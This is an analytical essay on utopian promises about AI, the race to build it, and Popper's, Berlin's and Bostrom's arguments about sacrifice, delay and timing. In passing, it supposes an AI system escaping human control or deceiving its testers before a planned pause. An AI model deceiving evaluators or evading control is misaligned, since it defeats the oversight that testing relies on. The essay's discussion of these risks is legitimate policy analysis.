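# Utopian Promises of AI and the Race to Build It

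## The promises made for AI and what is meant by a race

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that once required human intelligence. The people who build and fund the most capable systems, and some of the governments that host them, have made very large promises about what AI will bring. Some promise cures for most diseases, much longer lives and wealth for everyone. Others promise that whoever succeeds first will hold lasting power over rivals. Both kinds of promise serve as arguments for building quickly and against slowing down. The philosopher Karl Popper warned that people can use the promise of a good enough future to excuse almost any sacrifice in the present, and critics of the AI companies think this is happening now. Defenders of speed answer that the diseases and the rivals are real, and that delay also harms people.

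The promises mostly concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. It also notes that more and more companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, now openly aim for superintelligence.

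### Four versions of the promise

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made the bluntest version of the promise in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he wrote that more technology can solve any material problem and called AI a "universal problem solver". He wants intelligence and energy to become so cheap that physical goods cost no more than pencils, and he thinks humanity could then grow to 50 billion people or more. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign to demoralize society. He also denies being a utopian and says that change only happens at the margin. David Meyer (2023) disputes that denial in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.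 The claim about murder is hard to reconcile with the denial, because someone who thinks at the margin would want to know how many people would die because of a particular delay and how many it might save.

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that put numbers on the promise and argued for it. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't expect it to transform the world overnight, because cells grow at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, and laws and habits get in the way. So he asks, field by field, how much extra intelligence helps when other things also limit progress.

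Amodei thinks AI would help biology a great deal. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that the main shortage is talent and that many such discoveries could be made in parallel. He guesses that AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

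If he is right, the benefits include treatment or prevention for nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of 150 years. For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20 percent economic growth a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, it would take about the full ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 a head, income would reach roughly $12,400 after ten years, which is near China's level, but only about $5,000 after five.

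Amodei acknowledges that his list of cures rests on no rigorous method, and he is less confident about economic growth than about medicine. He also thinks it is dangerous "to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms", which is close to what critics accuse his industry of doing.

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* is more confident and gives fewer numbers. Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote it in June 2025. The title borrows the term "singularity", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman writes that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thinks that with both of these and good governance, people can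 in theory have anything else.

In his account, feedback drives this, as AI speeds up AI research, robots build more robots, and the price of intelligence falls toward the price of electricity. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and hopes the new wealth will pay for new policies. He says developers should first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems act toward what people really want over the long term. Then they should make superintelligence cheap and keep it from concentrating in any one person, company or country. He does not mention any rival in the essay.

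The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which came out a month later, is mainly about rivals. In the introduction, three senior officials write that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They say whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap economic and military benefits. They compare the contest to the space race and call the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". Winning, they write, "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing" for the American people, with new drugs, materials and sources of energy, and with scholars reading ancient scrolls that had seemed unreadable.

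### What everyone can have and what only one side can have

These texts contain two different promises. The abundance promise is that advanced AI will bring cures, long life and wealth that many people can share, whoever builds it. The advantage promise is that it will give its first builder power over rivals. A cancer drug discovered first in Shanghai would still treat patients in Ohio, but countries can't share dominance, because one has it only if the others don't. Little on the White House list of drugs, materials and scrolls requires the United States to finish first, yet the officials present the whole list as the reward for winning.

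Allies have noticed the difference. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in the center's *Noteworthy* (2025) that calling for "dominance" is awkward when the United States is also asking friendly countries to build on American technology. Some of those governments already worry about how much they depend on American cloud companies.

Andreessen argues that abundance spreads, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. But that figure comes from technologies whose owners wanted to sell them, so it is weak evidence about a technology whose owner might prefer to keep it.

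The strong form of the advantage promise is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Amadori and colleagues explain why some people expect one. Once AI takes over the work of AI research, the leader would improve faster than anyone behind, so even a small lead would keep growing. The leader would then use its AI for hacking, drones, missile defense and new weapons, until it could disable an opponent's forces with little harm to itself. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a country three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

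All of this assumes that the builders stay in control of the AI. If they lose control, the same rapid progress becomes an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will get, but disagree about whether its builders will stay in control. A third group expects AI to take over much human work without making anyone ruler of the world or causing human extinction. People in this group can still believe much of the abundance promise, but they have little reason to expect anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

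Amodei's 2024 essay joins the two promises. After chapters on health and poverty, he turns to peace and admits that he sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy. He therefore proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, block or delay its adversaries' access to them, and scale up quickly. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that support its strategy (the carrot). In his view, even the adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and take the offer. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

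Earlier in the essay, the cures were for the whole world, but by this point a coalition can grant or withhold them. Amodei makes this connection because he thinks an authoritarian state with the best AI could overpower everyone else. That is a separate argument and needs its own evidence. Even if the chapter on cancer is convincing, it doesn't show whether military superiority is achievable or safe to pursue.

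### Who is racing

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states hurry, even if that reduces safety, because they think being first matters. Ordinary business rivalry becomes a race when a developer cuts testing short to release sooner. Because believing that being first brings a benefit is enough to start a race, two sides can race even when the benefit doesn't exist.

The race to build AI involves two separate contests. In one, American companies compete with each other, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory in which both players would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. No company wants to slow down alone without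 some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

The other contest is between the United States and China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, relays a Reuters report that the Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the country would lose its edge over China. Qi writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and quotes Chinese experts who think that both the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one want to contain China. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) warn that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff".

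Losing an AI race can be worse for a state than for a company. A company that comes second usually still has customers, but a state may be unable to respond once a rival has a decisive strategic advantage. Because the word "race" is used for both contests, it is easy to defend a company's rush for market share with an argument about national survival.

### What slowing down could mean

The most drastic proposal is a halt, in which developers stop training more capable models, either for a set time or until they meet some condition. A milder proposal is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for this. Martin attributes the preference for pacing to fatalism in the industry. If someone is bound to invent the technology eventually, the reasoning goes, an indefinite pause is impractical,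 but slowing down a little might leave enough time to get the safeguards right.

Safety rules that take time can delay a model's release without slowing research. In his policy essay, Amodei proposes that outside testers examine every model above a certain level of computing power for dangers in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. A model that passed would be delayed by the length of the test.

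People who argue against slowing down often don't say which kind of slowdown they mean. Johnson spoke against a moratorium days after Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Andreessen's charge of murder applies to "any deceleration", which includes a two-month safety test as well as a ten-year ban.

### When a promise is a reason to hurry

The promise of abundance is a reason to build AI soon, while the promise of advantage is a reason to build it before rivals do. If AI is going to cure a disease, a year's delay means another year of deaths from that disease, whether one company slows down or all of them do. A country that slows down alone may lose a great deal to its rivals, but if they all slow by the same amount, each keeps its place. A slowdown that everyone kept to would therefore address the argument from advantage but not the argument from abundance.

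Neither good arrives if the technology goes badly wrong. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. If he is right and haste makes the risks worse, a bigger promise means there is more to lose by rushing. But if haste adds little risk, the sick have a strong case for moving fast. A promise is a good reason to hurry when the gain from hurrying, whether an earlier benefit or keeping a dangerous power from a rival, outweighs the added chance of disaster. When people cite the promise without making that comparison, it only makes their haste look justified. The dispute over AI is largely about whether its promises are now a good reason to hurry or only make haste look justified.

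## Popper's warning about promises of an ideal future

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher, best known for his work on science. He began his main political books in New Zealand around the start of the Second World War and called them his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He wanted to understand how people with good intentions come to support tyranny, and part of his answer was that they reason badly about the future. They settle on an ideal society, treat the present as a means to it, and can then excuse almost anything. His main example was Plato's ideal state, so anyone who applies the argument to AI has to show that it fits.

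### The argument of "Utopia and Violence"

Popper's *Utopia and Violence* (1948) began as a lecture in Brussels in June 1947. He starts from a view of rational action that most people would accept and shows how it can lead to violence:

1. An action is rational if it makes the best use of the available means to reach some end. Without an end in mind, nobody can say whether an action is rational.
2. Politics consists of actions. So rational politics must first fix its final end, a fairly detailed picture of the ideal society, and only then choose the means.
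3. Neither science nor argument can settle which final end is right. Physics can tell people how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not whether they should.
4. People with different ideals therefore can't always settle their differences by discussion. Since each side needs one definite aim before it can act, each has to win the others over or crush them.
5. The road to the ideal is long, and people change their minds on the way. A change of aim would waste the sacrifices already made, so the planners have to protect the aim from doubt for decades, with propaganda, censorship and force.

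Popper accepts that people judge actions by their ends, but he rejects the demand for a final end, because a government can act rationally against an epidemic without knowing what a perfect society looks like. He thinks arguing about ends is worthwhile, even though it may not produce agreement. A 2018 blog post, *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism*, examines his argument premise by premise and concludes that it shows only that utopianism tends toward violence. The post also objects that Popper counts propaganda and the suppression of criticism as violence, which makes his conclusion easier to reach. It would be wrong for a government to manipulate everyone into sharing its ideal, but it is odd to call that violence.

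Later in the essay Popper writes that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". If people may sacrifice the present generation because its time will soon be over, they may sacrifice the next for the same reason, and the one after that, and nobody gets to enjoy the result. He adds that nobody should balance one person's misery against another person's happiness. If he means this literally, it is too strict, because it would forbid a town to build a road for convenience, since somebody will eventually get hurt on it.

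Popper's rule is to fight concrete evils and leave the pursuit of happiness to private life. He suggests fighting poverty with a guaranteed minimum income, and disease with hospitals and medical schools. He thinks people can agree about such evils more easily than about ideals, because those who suffer from them can describe them, while we know ideal societies only from dreams. The 2018 post questions whether people agree that much. It notes that they also disagree about which evils are worst, and that views of what counts as a serious problem change, as they did with bullying and sexual harassment. That's true, but a disagreement about whether to spend more on cancer or malaria is still easier to handle than one about what society is for, because people can split the budget.

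### Small reforms and the limits of knowledge

In chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper distinguished utopian social engineering, which remakes society to fit a fixed picture of an ideal future, from piecemeal social engineering, which makes small, correctable reforms aimed at evils people already suffer. He had worked out much of the chapter in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, where he explains why even a benevolent planner would probably fail. Rebuilding a society causes much inconvenience for a long time, so the planner has to ignore many complaints. Some will be reasonable, and a planner who can't hear them can't find out whether the plan is working.

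In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) uses London's Elizabeth Line to illustrate how long such a plan would take. The line was first proposed in 1919 and opened in 2022. If one railway takes a century, building a new society would take several generations of leaders, each of whom might prefer a different plan.

Alexander thinks Popper's most important objection is that planners can't know enough to redesign a whole society, because nobody has enough experience of doing it. As Alexander points out, this doesn't show that such knowledge is impossible, since people might gain the experience by trying. But the Soviet Union did try, and Alexander takes its failure as evidence that Popper was right. Soviet planners judged factories partly by how much raw material they used, so the workers made their products bigger. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev complained that chandeliers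 had become heavy enough to tear out of the ceiling.

In the 1940 lecture, Popper compares social reform to ordinary engineering. Engineers can design a whole factory in advance, he says, only because earlier engineers made mistakes and corrected them. A sensible engineer builds and adjusts a model before putting a new engine into production. In the same way, he argues, social reformers should change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and watch what happens. If such a reform goes wrong, he writes, "the damage is not very great", and putting it right is not very hard.

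### Berlin and the size of the prize

Popper's warning depends little on how good the promised future is. He addresses the point only briefly, saying that the argument for making one generation miserable for the sake of later ones is "improved neither by a high degree of promised happiness" nor by a larger number of generations who would benefit. He doesn't explain why promises of such large benefits appeal so strongly to people.

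Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, comes closer to explaining it in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a prize address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988. He first argues that the idea of a perfect society is incoherent because good things conflict. For example, strict justice rules out mercy, and complete liberty for the strong destroys the weak. He adds that every solution to a social problem creates new, unforeseen problems.

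Berlin then asks what follows if someone believes in a final solution anyway. If it were possible to make humanity just, happy and creative forever, "what could be too high a price to pay for that?" Any number of deaths is finite and the promised good is endless, so no death toll could outweigh it. He compares this to making an omelette with no limit on the number of eggs broken, and attributes that faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao. A believer who is certain of the only path can also blame all resistance on ignorance or malice, and so has no reason to listen to it.

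Berlin takes his reply from the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who wrote that an infinitely remote end is a trap. Herzen thought an end should be at least as near as a worker's wage. Berlin adds that only the sacrifice is certain. The eggs get broken and people get used to breaking them, but "the omelette remains invisible".

Berlin is less strict than Popper about trade-offs. He thinks they are unavoidable and allows that sacrifices for short-term goals may be justified when people are desperate enough. He objects to promises of a prize so large that it would justify any sacrifice. His version is therefore more useful for AI, where the promises differ greatly in kind. The 95 percent fall in cancer deaths that Amodei hopes for would be an enormous but finite benefit, so people can ask how much danger it is worth. That question is hard when the danger is human extinction,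 but people can still argue both sides. If someone promises the solution to every material problem, or a permanent victory for democracy, it is much harder to say what sacrifice would be too great.

### Whether the promises made for AI fit

The heads of the leading AI companies say that their technology could be catastrophic and build it anyway, and the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper borrows the legal rule that nobody makes a good judge in their own case. Executives who decide how much danger the public should accept from their own products are judging their own case. They may judge correctly, but others have good reason to want someone else to check.

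Popper's account of how utopians treat dissent partly fits AI's promoters. When Andreessen calls it murder to slow AI down and lists risk management among the enemy's ideas, he sounds like the "impassioned preacher" whom Popper contrasts with an impartial judge. But Andreessen only insults his critics and has no power to silence them. Amodei and Altman both discuss the dangers of AI themselves. Popper's utopian planner can't risk doing so, because admitting doubt about the plan would threaten it.

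Popper and Herzen were worried about goals so distant that the people who made sacrifices for them would never see them achieved. Most AI promises are nearer. Amodei expects a century of progress in biology within five to ten years of powerful AI, and Altman expects abundance in the 2030s. If they are right, most of the people who bear the risk will live to get the cures. This looks more like a gamble that puts everyone at risk, most of them without a say, than like the sacrifice of one generation for another. If the 2030s pass and the companies keep postponing the date, Herzen's complaint will fit much better. It already partly applies to Andreessen's hope for 50 billion people, most of whom don't exist yet.

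Defenders can also point out that there is no blueprint. Andreessen wants cheap energy and a much larger population, Altman wants superintelligence spread widely, and the White House wants American dominance, but none of them describes a finished society as Plato did. Popper thought utopian planning led to violence because planners have to protect a fixed aim, whereas a company can change its mind about what AI is for without wasting most of its work. The 2018 post on Popper notes that his definition leaves out utopians who have no blueprint and simply keep pursuing progress. Andreessen, if he is a utopian at all, is one of these. The post suggests that such utopians would cope better with changes of opinion.

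The developers disagree about what a good society would be, but they are fixed on the means, agreeing that someone should build superintelligence first. So they may listen to a critic who wants AI used for something different, but a critic who doubts that anyone should build superintelligence threatens the whole enterprise. Popper didn't discuss this case, and his argument applies to it only loosely.

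Another reply is that AI comes out of a market, where companies compete and customers can refuse to buy, so there is no central planner for Popper to object to. This answers the charge of dictatorship well, but Popper would have rejected it as an argument for leaving the companies alone. He admired the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, but he also wanted the state to protect "the economically weak from the economically strong" and to give up the principle of non-intervention, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The market reply also gets weaker if one company pulls far ahead. Popper thought political theorists should ask how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage, instead of asking who ought to rule. A company or country with a decisive strategic advantage would be very hard to keep in check, however good its initial intentions.

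Amodei's "entente" of democracies comes closest to the pattern Popper described. Popper wrote that the utopian must "win over, or else crush" all competitors, and Amodei's carrot and stick have much the same purpose. But Popper insisted on the difference between attack and defense, and he saw no reason why an international police force shouldn't work. He would accept a coalition that armed itself to resist aggression, but one that wanted its victory to be permanent, an "eternal 1991", would need more justification. He also noted that the Allies developed the atomic bomb out of fear of the Nazis and used it after Nazism was beaten.

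The best defense of the AI promises is that disease is a concrete evil. Popper lists it as one himself, and nobody needs a theory of the perfect society to want a child cured of leukemia. Critics can answer that he also said to fight such evils "by direct means" and warned against fighting them by way of a distant ideal. Using AI to search for new antibiotics is direct, but building a superintelligence and expecting it to cure everything is much less so. Still, medical schools are indirect too, because they spend years training people before they treat anyone, and Amodei's claim that biology is short of talent is a roughly similar argument for building AI.

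The promise of cures isn't utopian in Popper's sense as long as the people making it will say which cures they expect and what risks they would accept to get them. Andreessen's claim that technology can solve any material problem is much closer to utopian, especially when he uses it to condemn any delay. Amodei's essay contains both kinds of promise.

### Gebru and Torres on utopian thinking in AI

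The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the best-known case that the pursuit of AGI is a utopian project. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which mocks technology executives for promising that AGI will bring utopia "any day now" for seven trillion dollars. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism, which favors using technology to enhance people, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They argue that the ethical framework behind much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in eugenics.

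Popper predicted that utopian planners would find real people unsuited to their new society and would try to remold them to fit it. Eugenics is a clear example of people trying to remold others. Transhumanism need not involve this, since an adult who chooses a longer life or a better memory isn't forcing anything on anyone. It would come closer to what Popper feared if some people decided for everyone what humanity ought to become.

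In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan calls TESCREAL a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and questions whether the label is informative. If the connections are loose, a flaw in one movement doesn't discredit the others. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes a related distinction between the general concept of AI safety and particular conceptions of it. The ideas that critics attack as TESCREAL belong to one conception, which has its own view of AGI's place in human history. Someone can reject that view and still want AI to be safe. *Views on AI aren't binary* also asks critics to acknowledge good faith where they find it.

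These replies convincingly rebut guilt by association. An idea's history is also weak evidence about whether it's true, and AI could cure cancer even if the first people to hope for this had terrible politics. A charge of utopianism has to be based on how people use the promise now.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI companies and their investors rely on a longtermist ethics that justifies sacrifices today "in the name of a supposedly greater tomorrow", and it offers Andreessen's remark about murder as an example. The description is close to Popper's, but the example is a poor one. The deaths Andreessen lists, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, are already happening, so an argument about them isn't longtermist. His argument is flawed because it counts the deaths AI could prevent but not the deaths it could cause. People who fear extinction can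 make the same mistake if they treat a large enough danger as justifying any amount of coercion.

### What Popper's advice leaves out

Popper wrote that many ideals once dismissed as impossible had come true, among them institutions that keep the peace within a state, and he didn't consider a plan utopian just because it was ambitious. So it isn't quite fair to say, as his critics do, that he would have ruled out some of the best reforms in history. Alexander has a better version of the objection, which is that Popper offers a false choice between fixing one institution and rebuilding everything. Many problems are connected, and a reformer may have to tackle several at once.

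Alexander explains this with a picture from evolutionary biology, in which better societies stand on higher ground. A walker who only goes uphill will get stuck at the top of the nearest hill, even if a mountain stands across the valley. To reach the mountain, the walker has to go down first. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both leaders had a vision of the society they wanted, but neither planned every detail or tried to rebuild everything.

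An enthusiast for AI could say the same about lost jobs and a dangerous few years on the way to abundance. Popper distrusted this kind of reasoning because it asks people to accept being worse off now for the sake of a better future. Alexander's safeguard is that the hardship must be one "that people are willing to bear", and both the New Deal and Attlee's reforms had enthusiastic support. Roosevelt and Attlee also had to face the voters, but the head of an AI company doesn't, so for AI the safeguard would have to come from laws or some other form of public consent.

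The limits of piecemeal reform are also hard to define. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper classed the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal while he was writing his political books, and only later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that the distinction between piecemeal and utopian reform is difficult to maintain on Popper's narrow view of reason, which covers the choice of means but not ends. A piecemeal reformer has to choose ends too, if only by deciding which evil to fight first.

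Afisi (2020) stresses in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering* that Popper wanted boldness in theory and caution in action. That advice is easy to follow in most sciences, where a wrong theory does no harm on paper. It is harder to follow in AI because researchers learn what a more powerful system can do by building one, which may already be dangerous.

The most serious gap in Popper's method of trial and error is irreversible mistakes. AI companies often work piecemeal. They release a model, find out what is wrong with it and fix the next one, which works tolerably well for a chatbot that gives bad advice. It wouldn't work for a system that escaped human control, or for a weapon that let its owner dominate everyone else, because there might be no chance to correct the error. Popper knew that such technologies existed, and in 1947 he thought the new weapons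 might destroy civilization within a decade, but his method offers no way to handle an error of that size. At most, it implies that developers should keep each step small enough to reverse and learn from it before taking the next. That favors going slowly, but people who are already ill can object that delay could harm them. A death from a disease that AI could have cured is also irreversible, and Popper thought that those who suffer now have the first claim on our help.

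## The case that delay costs lives

If people who are suffering now have the first claim on our help, those who want to slow AI down have to justify the harm that delay does to them. Cancer alone kills almost 10 million people a year. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer, explains and then questions the argument that if AI can cure the disease, anyone who slows it down is letting people die. Supporters of faster development call the victims of delay an "invisible graveyard".

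When a new drug harms patients, their families know what to blame, but if a good drug arrives five years late, nobody can tell which of the people who died in the meantime it would have saved. Nobody sues over the delay, and no official resigns. Regulators therefore have a reason to be more cautious than is good for patients, and the same could happen with AI.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

In June 2023, four months before his manifesto, Andreessen published a long essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) summarize its argument as being that AI can "make everything we care about better". NAB Amplify, a broadcasters' trade site, highlights a stronger claim, that developing AI is a moral obligation. In the manifesto, Andreessen built on that obligation to accuse those who slow AI down of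 murder.

"Murder" is the wrong word for delaying AI, because people who ask for a safety test don't intend anyone to die. Most people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. If the two were equally bad, anyone who bought a yacht instead of donating mosquito nets would be a murderer.

But the argument doesn't depend on calling these deaths murder. If a policy will predictably lead to more deaths, the people who choose it should count those deaths, whether or not they are to blame for them. Governments already do this when they set speed limits or decide how much evidence a new medicine needs. Andreessen still counts only the deaths that delaying AI would cause and leaves out those that building it faster could cause.

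### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts both in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is an unlikely ally for Andreessen, having spent much of his career warning about human extinction. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He now says that people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette wrongly assume humanity is safe if it doesn't play. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

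He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient might live for some months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient immediately, or it could add many healthy years. Whether to have it depends on the odds, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

The comparison works only on a person-affecting view, which holds that moral concern extends only to people who exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills about eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. Those eight billion will die anyway, so extinction deprives them only of the years they would otherwise have had.

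Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year. Someone with that risk every year would live about 1,400 years on average, because 1 divided by 0.0007 is a little over 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

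(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. A 90 percent chance of extinction would meet this condition, since a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 140 years, well above 40.

The famous figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years, which would require a cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, leaving people with 60 more years, the same calculation would still allow an enormous risk of one in three. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would allow a risk of two in three.

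### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, because safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. So Bostrom next assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the present rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work gains more expected life than the year's deaths take away. Rearranging the formula in his appendix gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

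risk at launch = (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

Here *m₀* is the current yearly death rate (1/40), *m₁* is the yearly rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast safety work reduces the risk. Because this threshold doesn't depend on the date, someone who repeats the calculation every year won't keep putting off the launch. The results below assume that the risk today is 50 percent.

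| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The first row gives the strangest result. If safety research is making almost no progress, the best plan in the model is to launch at once and accept an even chance of extinction, because waiting reduces the risk so little while people keep dying. The arithmetic is right, but the model treats the rate of progress as fixed, whereas most people who heard that safety research had stalled would look for a better way to do it. Nobody knows the actual rate, so we can't tell which row describes our situation.

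Bostrom then adds three complications. One is that many people care less about distant years, and he finds that discounting them usually favors a later launch. At his middle rate, each year counts 3 percent less than the one before. In the simple model, this shrinks 40 expected years to about 18 and 1,400 to about 33, so the acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom points out that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. He models this with a curve from health economics. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long would then be worth about 14 times as much, and the limit on acceptable risk would be about 93 percent. The last complication is that life after a successful launch might be much better than life now, which favors launching sooner. With all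 three complications included, he finds that the best delay is usually still a matter of years. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and safety work reduces it at a moderate speed.

### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI is built. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, and then diminishing returns.

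A month of waiting therefore adds the most safety just after the capability arrives. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. In some of his scenarios, speeding up the first stage is also worthwhile. In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years, and the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

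Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. The chance of failing each test equals the system's actual risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Passing therefore doesn't show that a system is safe, though the tests can catch a very dangerous one. They also improve the expected outcome, because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. He stresses that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

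That condition is hard to meet in a race. A developer that has hurried to be first would have to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping, and Bostrom puts the leader's advantage at a few months. His plan also assumes that a finished system does no harm until someone chooses to deploy it. A system that could deceive its testers or escape from them would be dangerous before the pause began.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It leaves out future generations and assumes that someone can control the timing. He warns that a pause could push research into secret or military programs, or become a permanent ban. A pause that came too early might also make people less willing to try again when it mattered. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they count less against a short safety test than against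 a worldwide moratorium.

### Who would accept the deal

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom publish what amounts to an argument for acceleration and then, when anyone objects, say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Bostrom told online critics with a similar complaint that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better view, and philosophers often study one part at a time. That is a fair defense of writing the paper but a weaker defense of how he wrote it, since he states flatly that superintelligence is like surgery and not like roulette, when that depends on the view he has adopted for the sake of argument.

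Häggström also doubts that the model captures what people want. He guesses that the average person, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse, let alone 95 percent, for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, diminishing returns on extra years can't explain the refusal. Someone who cared only about lifespan and refused a 1 percent risk would have to think that 1,400 years are barely 1 percent better than 40. People probably either don't believe the offer or care about things the model leaves out, such as whether humanity carries on after them.

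Bostrom does consider people's love for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This leaves out the wish for humanity to continue. When critics raised that, he answered that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. They do, but people who care less about future generations can still care whether there are any.

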